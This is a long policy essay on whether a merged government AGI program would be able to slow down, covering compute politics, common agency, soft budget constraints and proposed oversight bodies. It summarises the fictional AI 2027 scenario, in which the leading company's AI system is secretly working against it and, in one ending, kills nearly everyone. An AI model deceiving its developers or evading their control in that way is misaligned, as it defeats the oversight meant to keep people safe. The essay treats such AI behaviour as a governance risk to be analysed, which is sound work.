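Some people at OpenAI disliked the emphasis on ChatGPT. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that researchers on projects less closely related to ChatGPT had struggled to get enough compute, and that several senior people had left. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, denied that it was neglecting long-term research, which he said still received most of its compute. Both accounts could be accurate, since particular teams can be short of compute even when long-term research as a whole gets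 most of it.

At Meta, executives disagreed mainly about what the AI researchers should work on. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created a new AI division under Alexandr Wang, an outside recruit. According to a New York Times report that December, other senior executives, who had products to run, wanted Wang's researchers to use data from Facebook and Instagram to improve the company's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with the best models from OpenAI and Google first.

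Meta also had a team that did not tell its principal the whole truth. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that staff had "fudged a little bit" on the published results of Llama 4, released in April 2025, by using different versions of the model for different tests. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was furious and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had fallen out with the company's new leadership by then, but his account fits the ordinary problem of a manager having to judge a team by results the team itself produces.

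Some of these disputes can slow development. A fight over chips can leave a promising project short of computing power, and a demand for better advertising can draw researchers away from frontier work. The disputes mostly show that teams with the same owner still have many reasons to fight. The public learns about them mainly through leaks and departing employees, so the record probably contains more quarrels than successful compromises.

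### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI's best-known attempt to reserve resources for safety began in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

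The promise was also weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply was growing fast. If the supply grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement when during the four years the team would get its share, so managers could refuse a request without clearly breaking the promise.

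Most of the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to its safety team comes from people who had left or were unhappy with the company, and OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter. But the accounts are consistent, and the team's leader complained publicly. It is reasonable to conclude that teams with more immediate uses for the chips got them ahead of the safety researchers.

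OpenAI requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of its most capable models, so a team that wants to train one has to use some of its computing power on safety. The alignment team of 2023 had to ask for its chips, and managers could tell it to wait. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running a model to produce answers or actions) that it covered. This is 20% of a much narrower total than the one in the 2023 promise.

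## Would the authority be free, and willing, to slow down?

A team in a government program might have several places to apply for chips if its managers refused, whereas a team at OpenAI has no second board of directors to ask. In the United States, the president, both chambers of Congress and at least two departments would have some say over the program, and they could disagree about how fast it should go. Or they might agree to go fast, because many of them would have backed the program in order to beat China.

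### One team with several sponsors

Economists call it "common agency" when several principals try to influence the same agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out the general theory in 1986. The homeowner who hired two builders would have this problem if her husband could also pay them with his own money. If she told a builder to wait for the inspector, the builder could ask her husband to pay for the next stage.

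Extra principals can speed a team up or slow it down, depending on whether each of them can fund the work or each can block it. Suppose a team wants to start a risky training run and has four possible sponsors. All four are cautious, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If one sponsor's money is enough, the chance that the run goes ahead is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

If the team needs all four to agree, the chance is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. Real sponsors would influence each other, and news of a Chinese breakthrough might sway them all at once. The more alike they think, the closer both figures come to 20%.

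Disagreement among principals can also protect an agent from all of them. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott showed this in a 1996 model of American government. Suppose a program spends 45% of its compute on capability research. The president would prefer 10%, the Senate 30% and the House 50%. A law to cut the share needs all three to agree, and the House will refuse, so the program can stay at 45%. If the House came to prefer 20%, all three would want a cut. A president can often change an agency's priorities without a new law, so a team is best protected when Congress has written its program into statute.

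The economist Avinash Dixit argued in the 1990s that when an agent answers to several principals, and each rewards its own task and discourages time spent on the others', the rewards partly cancel out. The agent then has little reason to work hard at anything. A team that had to please scientists, generals and several committees might therefore be slow.

### Who could fund or command an American program?

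The federal government does not run a merged program, but several federal bodies would have a claim on one.

| Body | What it could do | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| President | Direct departments and choose their heads | Spend money that Congress has not approved |
| Appropriations committees | Draft the bills that provide money | Run the program |
| Armed services committees | Draft the annual defence bill, which authorises programs and sets conditions | Provide the money |
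| Energy Department | Run the national laboratories and their supercomputers | Set its own budget |
| War Department's Super Intelligence Office | Bring AI into military use | Direct the Energy Department's laboratories |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and advise the president | Provide a budget for the departments |

The Energy Department already has the nearest thing to a national AI project, the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. President Trump created it by an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Secretary runs the mission, but the president's science adviser has "general leadership" of it and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary reports on it each year through both the science adviser and the budget director. Carrying out the order depends on funding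 from Congress.

Congress divides funding decisions among subcommittees. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has one for defence and another for energy and water, and the House has a similar pair. A merged program that drew on both the defence and energy departments would need money from bills that different subcommittees draft.

The 2027 budget shows how the president and Congress can support the same project but fund different things. FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the White House asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers under a new office and $7.1 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science, a 13% cut. The House bill offered the Office of Science $8.5 billion, including support for Genesis, according to *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official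 emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request and that the Senate's draft would limit Genesis work in three Energy Department offices to about $468 million.

A second principal probably slowed the work, though the argument was about money rather than the dangers of AI. Having a second principal also gave the program's leaders a reason to impress people. Darío Gil, the director of Genesis, told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress". The department's chief of staff had planned demonstrations at the White House and the Capitol because people sometimes "need to see it". Officials who depend on demonstrations will find it hard to justify spending a year looking for faults.

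The War Department, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, has its own AI organisation. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was renamed under a Trump order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The office's programs did not change. It supports a department-wide data platform and the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to analyse battlefield data. Its head reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

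Even one department can give a team more than one boss. In January 2026 the War Department grouped six innovation bodies under Michael. But *Pentagon Announces Realignment of Innovation Ecosystem* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one body's director answers directly to the Secretary of War, and another body keeps a legal reporting line to the deputy secretary.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Michael is also a member. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Its job is to coordinate, although it may sound like a single authority. Clayton's post as intelligence director gives him limited help. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative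 plan for government, criticizes Congress for never giving the intelligence director full control over the budgets of all the intelligence agencies. He has no control over the Energy Department's budget.

Under a June 2026 order, the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, also helps decide which new models the government should examine before release, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily.

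### When one sponsor says no

If the Energy Secretary refused to let a team start a large training run, the team could tell the War Department that the model would help defend military networks, ask a friendly senator to add money to the defence bill, or ask a company for computing time. Companies have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help. That is more than five times the Senate's proposed limit for one year, although the promises may cover several years.

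Edward Teller did much the same when he took his case for a second weapons laboratory to the Air Force and Congress. More recently, the Pentagon tried from 2006 to drop a second engine that General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing for the F-35 fighter. Congress kept funding it until 2011, by which time the government had spent about $3 billion on the engine. Supporters had a reasonable argument, close to Niskanen's, that competition between two manufacturers would keep the price down. But for five years the Pentagon could not end the contest between its own contractors.

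Presidents sometimes win these disputes. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee tried to order the Air Force to spend almost $500 million on the B-70 bomber, which McNamara wanted to limit to a few prototypes. Kennedy persuaded the chairman, Carl Vinson, to drop the order, and the bomber never entered service.

A president who wanted to slow an AI program might find this harder today. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to leave unspent money that Congress has approved, though the Trump administration has disputed those restrictions. If Congress had approved money for frontier training, a president might have to ask it to cancel the funds. He could move the money to safety research only if the wording of the law allowed it.

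A second sponsor is much less useful to a team if the program controls all the suitable chips. The Genesis order, however, requires the Energy Secretary to look for computing resources at the department, other federal sites and companies. A merged program that grew out of Genesis could therefore begin with several organizations controlling the chips it depends on.

### A program created to win

The officials who would share authority over an American program have mostly been told to speed up. The Genesis order calls for "dramatic acceleration" in the development and use of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a similar instruction to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which also covered protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to keep America in the lead.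 Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* An accident or an election could change these instructions, but for now a government that took over the laboratories would be more likely to speed them up than to slow them down.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most careful treatment of how a merger would affect motives. It accepts that merging Western projects into one would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but gives three reasons why the reduction might be small. Teams inside the project might still race each other. Governments could regulate separate companies, so the alternative to a merger need not be an uncontrolled race. And competition sometimes helps safety, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look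 more responsible than their rivals. Customers may also reward safer products if they can tell which are safer.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has less need to race. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and could do so faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Inside the United States, extra bureaucracy and less variety of ideas could offset some of the lead gained by pooling.

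Forethought also considers model theft, because a stolen model wipes out a lead. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government security. But it would also be a more attractive target, and thieves might start trying earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones.

The reason for the merger matters most for pacing. If politicians created the project to reach AGI before China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than separate companies would have had. Forethought suggests this as a possibility but has no case to test it on. The cut to Thor production was reversed after Sputnik, which gives the idea some support.

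Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Its main concern is the concentration of power rather than speed. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its mistakes, and its close ties to the government would remove another independent check. The designers could add checks and balances, but a project with enormous power might ignore them. Forethought stresses that it is very uncertain, and that anyone sure a merger would be good should be less confident.

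### How much delay could a lead buy?

People who favour a merger can reply that an authority needs a lead before it can take the time to be careful. The argument is sound within limits, which a rough calculation shows.

Suppose the separate American laboratories would reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months and China in 24. Merging the laboratories and pooling their chips might cut the American time to 12.5 months, as in the earlier calculation from Gan's equations. The American lead would grow from 6 months to 11.5, so the merged program could pause for 5.5 months and still be 6 months ahead.

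It would arrive after 18 months, at the same time as the separate laboratories. The merger would have moved some of the development time to the stage where caution is most valuable, without slowing AI development overall. That could still be a large gain, because safety researchers would learn more from studying a nearly finished system than a weak one.

If the merger prompted China to finish in 20 months instead of 24, the program could pause for only 1.5 months before its lead fell below 6 months, or for 7.5 months if it was willing to use up the whole lead. Gan's common rule adds four years or more, and a slowdown that long would need China to slow down too. Restraint on one side would still help somewhat, because in Gan's model one careful laboratory out of three achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that bound them all.

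*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, shows how a government might use a lead in this way. In the story, the leading American company discovers that its most advanced AI system is probably working against it, while a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the company carries on, and its AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone.

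In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company executives and government officials votes to restrict the suspect system. Outside researchers join the company, find proof that the system is dangerous and help replace it with one that is easier to monitor. To stop China from catching up in the meantime, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move compute from the other American companies to the leading company, raising its share of the world's AI compute from a fifth to a half.

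The committee decides to slow down first, and the consolidation then makes up for some of the lost time. Without that decision, the merger would only have made the leading company faster. Even in this ending, the company builds a superintelligent system within months, and a small group gains immense power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan and say it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. Because the scenario is fiction, it is not evidence of how likely a real committee would be to vote the same way.

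### Is it rational to race China?

Most arguments for a fast national program assume that the United States has to race because China will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view and try to refute it. They list four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner enough power to dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who gets that power, and that other countries are racing or will race.

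On these assumptions, the contest looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table applies these payoffs to the two countries, with the American payoff first. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

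Both countries would prefer the top left box to the bottom right one, but each has a reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs are wrong because racing makes several disasters more likely, even for the winner. A hurried developer might lose control of its AI. A rival that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. They also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the others, so winning may be worth less than it seems.

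Suppose these corrections reduce the American payoff from racing alone to 2, and the payoff when both countries race to 1. If p is the probability that China will hold back, holding back is worth 3p to the United States, and racing is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better if p is above one half. With these numbers, racing is still the right choice against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true in general, but they think it is implausible that a rival is certain to race. They also think cooperation or carefully designed deterrence could make China more likely to hold back.

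Their argument gives an authority good reason to try diplomacy before assuming the worst, but it is less reassuring about a merged program whose announced purpose is to win. Chinese leaders who saw the United States pooling its laboratories could reasonably conclude that it planned to race. They would then be less likely to hold back, which would give the American authority more reason to hurry. A public commitment to use the merger to pace development might reduce this effect, but only if China could check that the program was keeping to it.

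### Why a funder may keep paying

An authority that wanted to slow down would still have to carry out its threats. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why a state may fail to do so. He described socialist governments that told state firms to live within their means, then rescued them with subsidies, cheap loans or tax relief when they lost money. Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint". Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to control their costs and wanted to invest almost without limit.

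Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a funder can rationally keep paying for a slow project that it would have rejected if it had known how long it would take. In their model, the funder cannot tell at the start which projects will be quick and which will be slow. By the time it finds out, it has already spent the first instalment and cannot get it back. If the finished project is worth more than the second instalment, the funder does better by paying. Managers foresee this and propose slow projects anyway.

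The same problem could weaken a safety rule. Suppose an authority bans a training method that is fast but hard to monitor, and promises to cancel any run that uses it. A run costs $2 billion, and the finished model is worth $3 billion. The banned method adds $1.5 billion of expected harm. The authority would refuse such a run at the start, because

3 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.5

A team uses the method secretly, and the authority finds out when $1.5 billion has gone and only $0.5 billion of the cost remains. Finishing now brings a net gain of

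3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Cancelling brings nothing. The authority is tempted to reprimand the team and let it finish.

More generally, let V be the value of the model, C the full cost of the run, S the money already spent and H the expected harm. The authority refuses the run at the start if H is greater than V − C. Once the run has started, it cancels only if H is greater than V − C + S. So the more money the authority has already spent, the more expected harm it will tolerate. If officials believe that China is about to finish a similar model, V also rises, and they will tolerate still more.

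The calculation leaves out what the other teams learn. If the authority forgives one run, every team will expect the same treatment, so an authority that plans to fund many runs has a reason to accept the loss and cancel this one. It is more likely to cancel if it cares about its reputation and its leaders expect to stay in office.

A merger could make the problem worse. Dewatripont and Maskin found that a single large funder is more likely to rescue a slow project than several small ones are. A small funder may run out of money and have to share the returns with a new funder, so it has less reason to supervise the project carefully, and the project becomes less valuable to rescue. But government departments are not small funders in this sense. Either the Energy Department or the War Department could probably afford to finish a nearly complete training run, so keeping them separate might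 give the team two chances of a rescue.

Generous funding can make a team hurry, but a team that can count on patient funding has more time to be careful. Dewatripont and Maskin also found that funders who refuse all rescues discourage valuable projects that take a long time. An AI team that expected to lose its money after a year would choose work it could finish in that time, and might skip tests to meet the deadline. An authority that wants a slow pace should therefore be generous to teams that are late and strict with teams that break its safety rules. This is difficult when a team claims that it broke a rule because it was late.

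Governments can cancel expensive science projects, especially early on. In 1993 Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in Texas. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug about 14 miles of tunnel, but the estimated total cost had risen above $11 billion, so most of the money was still unspent.

The AI companies' decisions in 2026 fit the same pattern. Anthropic threw away only three days of training, while OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept the model. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons, and developers can often repair a model. But an authority that discovers a problem late in a run will have a strong financial reason to keep the model, and the team that built it will be the first to point this out.

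## Which features of a merged program would decide its pace?

A team that has spent most of a training run's budget can make a strong case for finishing it. An authority that wants to be able to refuse must decide long before then who may start a run, who competes with whom and what the winners get. Six arrangements seem to matter most for pace. Most of them leave written records, so an observer could check them without understanding the models.

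### Who approves the runs and hands out the chips

An order to slow down works best when one office controls a chokepoint, as the American government did with nuclear tests and the AI companies did with compute in 2026. The office needs both the right to refuse a run and physical control of the chips. With only the right to refuse, it must rely on the teams to ask first.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes in detail how such approvals could work. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse based its seven features on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on precedents from other dangerous industries. She took no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Nobody has tried the seven features together in an AI project.

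She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse any training run that uses a new level of compute. The team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It would do so before and after the main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems, data or compute. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

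Under this rule, a run stays stopped if the board cannot agree. By contrast, when Brezhnev's officials could not agree on which missile to build, they built two. A board that could only give advice would be much weaker. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, can inspect the Energy Department's nuclear sites and require the department to respond to its recommendations, but the department may reject them.

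The plan also lets any technical employee stop a run through a designated colleague, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. This is a good way to handle an emergency, but it would do little to keep teams slow for years.

The increase in compute that triggers a review matters too. In 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure that allows for better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of evaluation at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's.

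Forethought, the research group that doubted the case for a single Western project, has also sketched an international one. *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a US-led organisation with nine founding countries, modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.

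The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer and releasing a model, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore speed up the program without its allies' consent, as long as it obeyed a safety policy passed with two-thirds of the votes and no ally used its kill switch.

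An observer judging any of these arrangements would want a list of every large group of chips and the people who can switch it on, then the record of applications to use them. An office that has never refused a run may have very careful teams, or it may approve everything. A team's behavior after a refusal is more informative, including whether it found chips elsewhere.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes seven features. Three of them, the board, the pause rules and the separate auditors, affect internal racing most directly because they make it harder for a team to gain by skipping a test. A fourth would limit how much AI systems could speed up the project's own research. None of the seven deals with pay, promotion or the number of rival development teams.

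Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a race between companies would undermine it. But if the project contained three divisions with separate budgets, the one closest to the threshold would have a reason to lobby to raise it.

### How many teams can build a complete system

The arguments for keeping several builders are old and quite good. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the Air Force could often develop weapons more efficiently by running competing projects in the early, cheap stages. This made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design would work, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the total cost.

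*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes and finishes only one. The table gives the average results, including those for building three prototypes at once, which are calculated from the same assumptions.

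| Plan | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves both time and money because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three prototypes at once is best. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the last plan, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor. That plan is the cheapest and slowest of the four, and the best if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

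Research teams work in parallel largely to save time, so by Nelson's reasoning an authority that wants to go slowly would try designs one at a time. But in Scherer's models, the best number of simultaneous projects rises with the value of the result, so officials who expected enormous benefits from AGI would have a reason to fund many teams. The wartime atomic bomb program started with five ways of making bomb material and took four of them into production.

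An authority might want that extra speed in safety research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will succeed. A program could pursue these lines at the same time and still train its frontier models one at a time.

Duplication can also make an organisation more reliable. Martin Landau opened a 1969 article with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could steer with other parts of the aircraft. He thought public agencies needed similar backups. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his claim that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. He wanted agencies to run competing strategies separately, like the groups in an experiment. Acquisition Talk applies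 this to the F-35 fighter, where officials committed early to one aircraft and had no alternative to compare it with.

Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on American public transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit*. Around San Francisco, a bus agency and a rail system served overlapping areas. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical faults and labour disputes. Because the operators were almost completely independent, one could keep running when the other failed, so together they were more reliable than either alone.

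Washington's single operator also did better than expected, mainly because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its managers apparently thought their job was to finish the railway, and they neglected the ageing buses for several years. A merged AI program with one builder could likewise concentrate on its next model and neglect the safety of models already in use.

Transport also differs from frontier AI in a way that matters here. A passenger can get to work if either the bus or the train is running, but a catastrophe at one AI builder harms everyone. If two independent builders each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

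1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

A second builder would make the program more likely to produce a powerful system, but it would also nearly double the danger.

### When duplicate teams help their principal

Early redundancy theory treated agencies as parts that fail at random. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modeled them as having their own aims. In his model, a principal decides how many agents should work on a task, and the agents choose which policy to follow or how hard to work. He found that duplication can help the principal when the agents disagree with her, but that it helps less if even one agent has aims close to hers.

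For example, suppose the authority wants a tool for detecting deception in AI models, and its only qualified team would rather train the next model. The team could do the job badly and report that the tool was impossible. If a second team were also working on the tool, the first could no longer be sure that its own failure would end the project. But if the second team wanted the tool, it might have built it without help, and the first could leave the work to it. In Ting's model, such collective action problems sometimes cause several agents to achieve less than one would.

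Ting also found that the principal may not need a duplicate agent if she can take the task away from the first one. This favours having few builders in a program meant to go slowly. An authority willing to use last year's models for a while can threaten to shut down its only frontier team more believably than an authority in a hurry, which can't easily do without that team. Ting's model covers whether an agent carries out the principal's policy, but not the danger or haste that rival builders might add.

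Rival teams could still expose each other's false claims, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser. But they would also have a reason to hurry if the winner got the next project.

### Rival reviewers without rival builders

A program might keep most of the benefit by having one team build frontier systems and two others try to find faults in them. Each reviewing team would need enough compute to run its own tests, full access to the model, and the power to stop it.

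Suppose each of two reviewers misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. They will probably share some blind spots, though. If 10% of serious faults are of a kind that neither knows how to find, both will miss a fault about 11% of the time, which is still much better than the 20% for a single reviewer.

Two reviewers would also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of safe models, together they would block 19% of them. The delays would hurt a program that had to beat a rival, but leaders who wanted a slow pace could tolerate them.

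Extra checkers can make a system less safe, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued about guards. One mistake might affect all of them, each might leave the work to the others, or the organisation might take bigger risks because it feels well protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three ideas. An AI authority could reduce shared mistakes by requiring its reviewers to use different methods, and reduce reliance on others by having each reviewer sign a separate report before seeing the other's.

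The best real example comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Academies found that the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally when they competed for warhead designs during the Cold War than after 1992, when they had stopped developing new warheads. Good review evidently did not require them to compete in building weapons. But the test ban had made a second opinion more valuable, and many of the reviewers had learned their skills during the years of competition.

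AI reviewers would have to keep learning too. The authority could let them train smaller models, or rebuild an old model from scratch to check whether they get the same result. It would also need to promise that reviewers could not take over the projects they review, so that nobody would gain by exaggerating a builder's faults.

Rivalry over plans can usefully slow a decision. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies proposed different transport systems before anyone built one. According to *Redundancy in Public Transit*, the dispute gave the state legislature time to think and made planners less likely to settle the result in advance. Nobody had foreseen the final design. The argument also became too personal, and the study recommended formal rules of procedure to prevent this.

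An observer could count the groups that have the chips, data, software and staff to train a complete frontier system. The program's organisation chart might show one builder and two reviewers, but if one of the reviewers could start a frontier run next month, the program has two builders. The observer could also check whether the reviewers can reproduce the builder's test results on their own.

### What teams gain by finishing first

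A program with only one team can still reward haste, for instance by promising its director a bonus for finishing before December. A program with several teams could avoid much of the race between them by fixing each team's supply of chips for two years and judging leaders by the safety of the whole program. The structural genomics groups, which had less to gain from coming first, did not rush their most important proteins.

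Because faults can appear long after a model is finished, officials could delay a promotion or part of a bonus until the model had been in use for a year. Team leaders might object, sometimes correctly, that their rewards were being delayed to check for other people's mistakes.

An observer would learn more from who gets promoted than from the written promotion rules. If the last five team leaders to win promotion all finished first, ambitious staff will conclude that finishing first is how to get promoted. An observer could also check what happened to people who stopped a run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* predicts that an organisation's incentives will favour people who take the less cautious view of a risk. It proposes a system like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three experts, ideally from outside an employee's chain of command, consider her objection.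 A representative could speak for her and keep her name secret. But secrecy can't protect a team leader who misses a deadline because she asked for more tests, so the authority would also have to protect her budget and career.

### Shares and the next contract

Researchers who joined a merged program might keep shares in their old companies. If those shares rose when their own division's model won, they would still have some of the financial incentive to compete that they had before the merger. The authority could exchange the shares at the start for shares in the whole program, at a rate that did not depend on later results. Each owner would then lose money if any division failed, and would gain no more from her own division's success than from another's.

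Shared ownership would still give everyone a reason to hurry, because they would be paid sooner if the program finished sooner. But if owners discount the future by 3% a year, as Gan assumes, a year's wait would cost them only about 3% of the shares' value. Employees who needed the money soon, or whose options were about to expire, would lose more.

Forethought's project would sell shares to countries, companies and individuals and divide the profits among them, but only countries would vote. Sharing the profits this way should help attract money and discourage outsiders from starting a rival project. But the countries voting on a release would also earn money from it. The project could contract its development to one company or several. If it asked companies to compete for each new model, it would recreate the follow-on contracts that kept American missile factories busy. A long contract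 that paid for safety tests as well as finished models would reduce the pressure to keep building new models, though it would also make a bad contractor harder to remove.

The contracts would be the best evidence. They would show whether payments depend on reaching a level of capability by a certain date, and whether they promise later work. Financial disclosures by senior staff would show who still owned shares in a former laboratory.

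### What the authority knows without asking the builders

An authority that learns about risk only from the teams building its systems will usually hear about it late. McNamara had analysts who did not work for the armed services. The Sandia weapons laboratory set up a full-time assessment team in the 1980s. According to the National Academies, this team answered to the laboratory's director and deputy director, which kept it independent of the designers. An authority could do the same within its own organisation by giving its assessors a separate line of command.

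*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes dividing safety oversight between two groups. Auditors would check whether teams followed the safety rules and whether those rules worked. Before each new stage, a risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of disaster, but it would have no part in deciding whether to go ahead. A 1983 report by the National Research Council stopped short of recommending a complete separation between the staff who assess risks and those who manage them, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify the separation, and suggests weekly meetings so that the two groups keep sharing information.

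Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the monitoring team's figures might be badly wrong. Recruiting for the team would also be hard, because a merged program would already employ many of the experts. Still, the authority could compare the team's estimates with the builders' own and ask more questions where they disagreed.

Information about foreign rivals needs the same protection. The paper proposes that a separate intelligence body track China's progress, because a team that builds AI has a reason to exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. Several scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project later concluded that poor estimates of German and Soviet progress were a main reason the project had rushed.

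To judge whether the risk team is independent, outsiders could ask whom it reports to, who decides its budget, and whether it has its own chips for testing models. They could also compare the dates of its estimates with those of the builders' reports. If the estimates always arrive a day after the builders' reports and give nearly the same numbers, they are probably not independent.

### What the founding law asks for

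If the law requires a program to build AGI before China does, every team can cite that goal to argue against waiting. The authority can counter that argument if the law also lists conditions for stopping. The law should specify what evidence triggers a stop, who judges that evidence, and what has to happen before work can restart.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes two suggestions that a founding law could use. The first is an international convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. The second is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. This second approach might reduce the incentive to race and make companies more willing to take part, but Forethought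 is unsure whether developers could separate the abilities in practice.

A one-month delay would be enough to call a meeting, but Gan's common rule adds a delay of more than four years, and an open-ended condition could add a much longer one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require a team to stop if it can't make a convincing safety case. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet make one for models far more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. It also recommends a fixed limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research, because research that moves 30 times as fast could need 30 times as many hours of human review.

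The draft treaty for Forethought's international project sets no deadline. It describes the project's purpose as building safe, secure and beneficial AGI, and grants the developer a monopoly partly to give it time to slow down. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the alignment problem.

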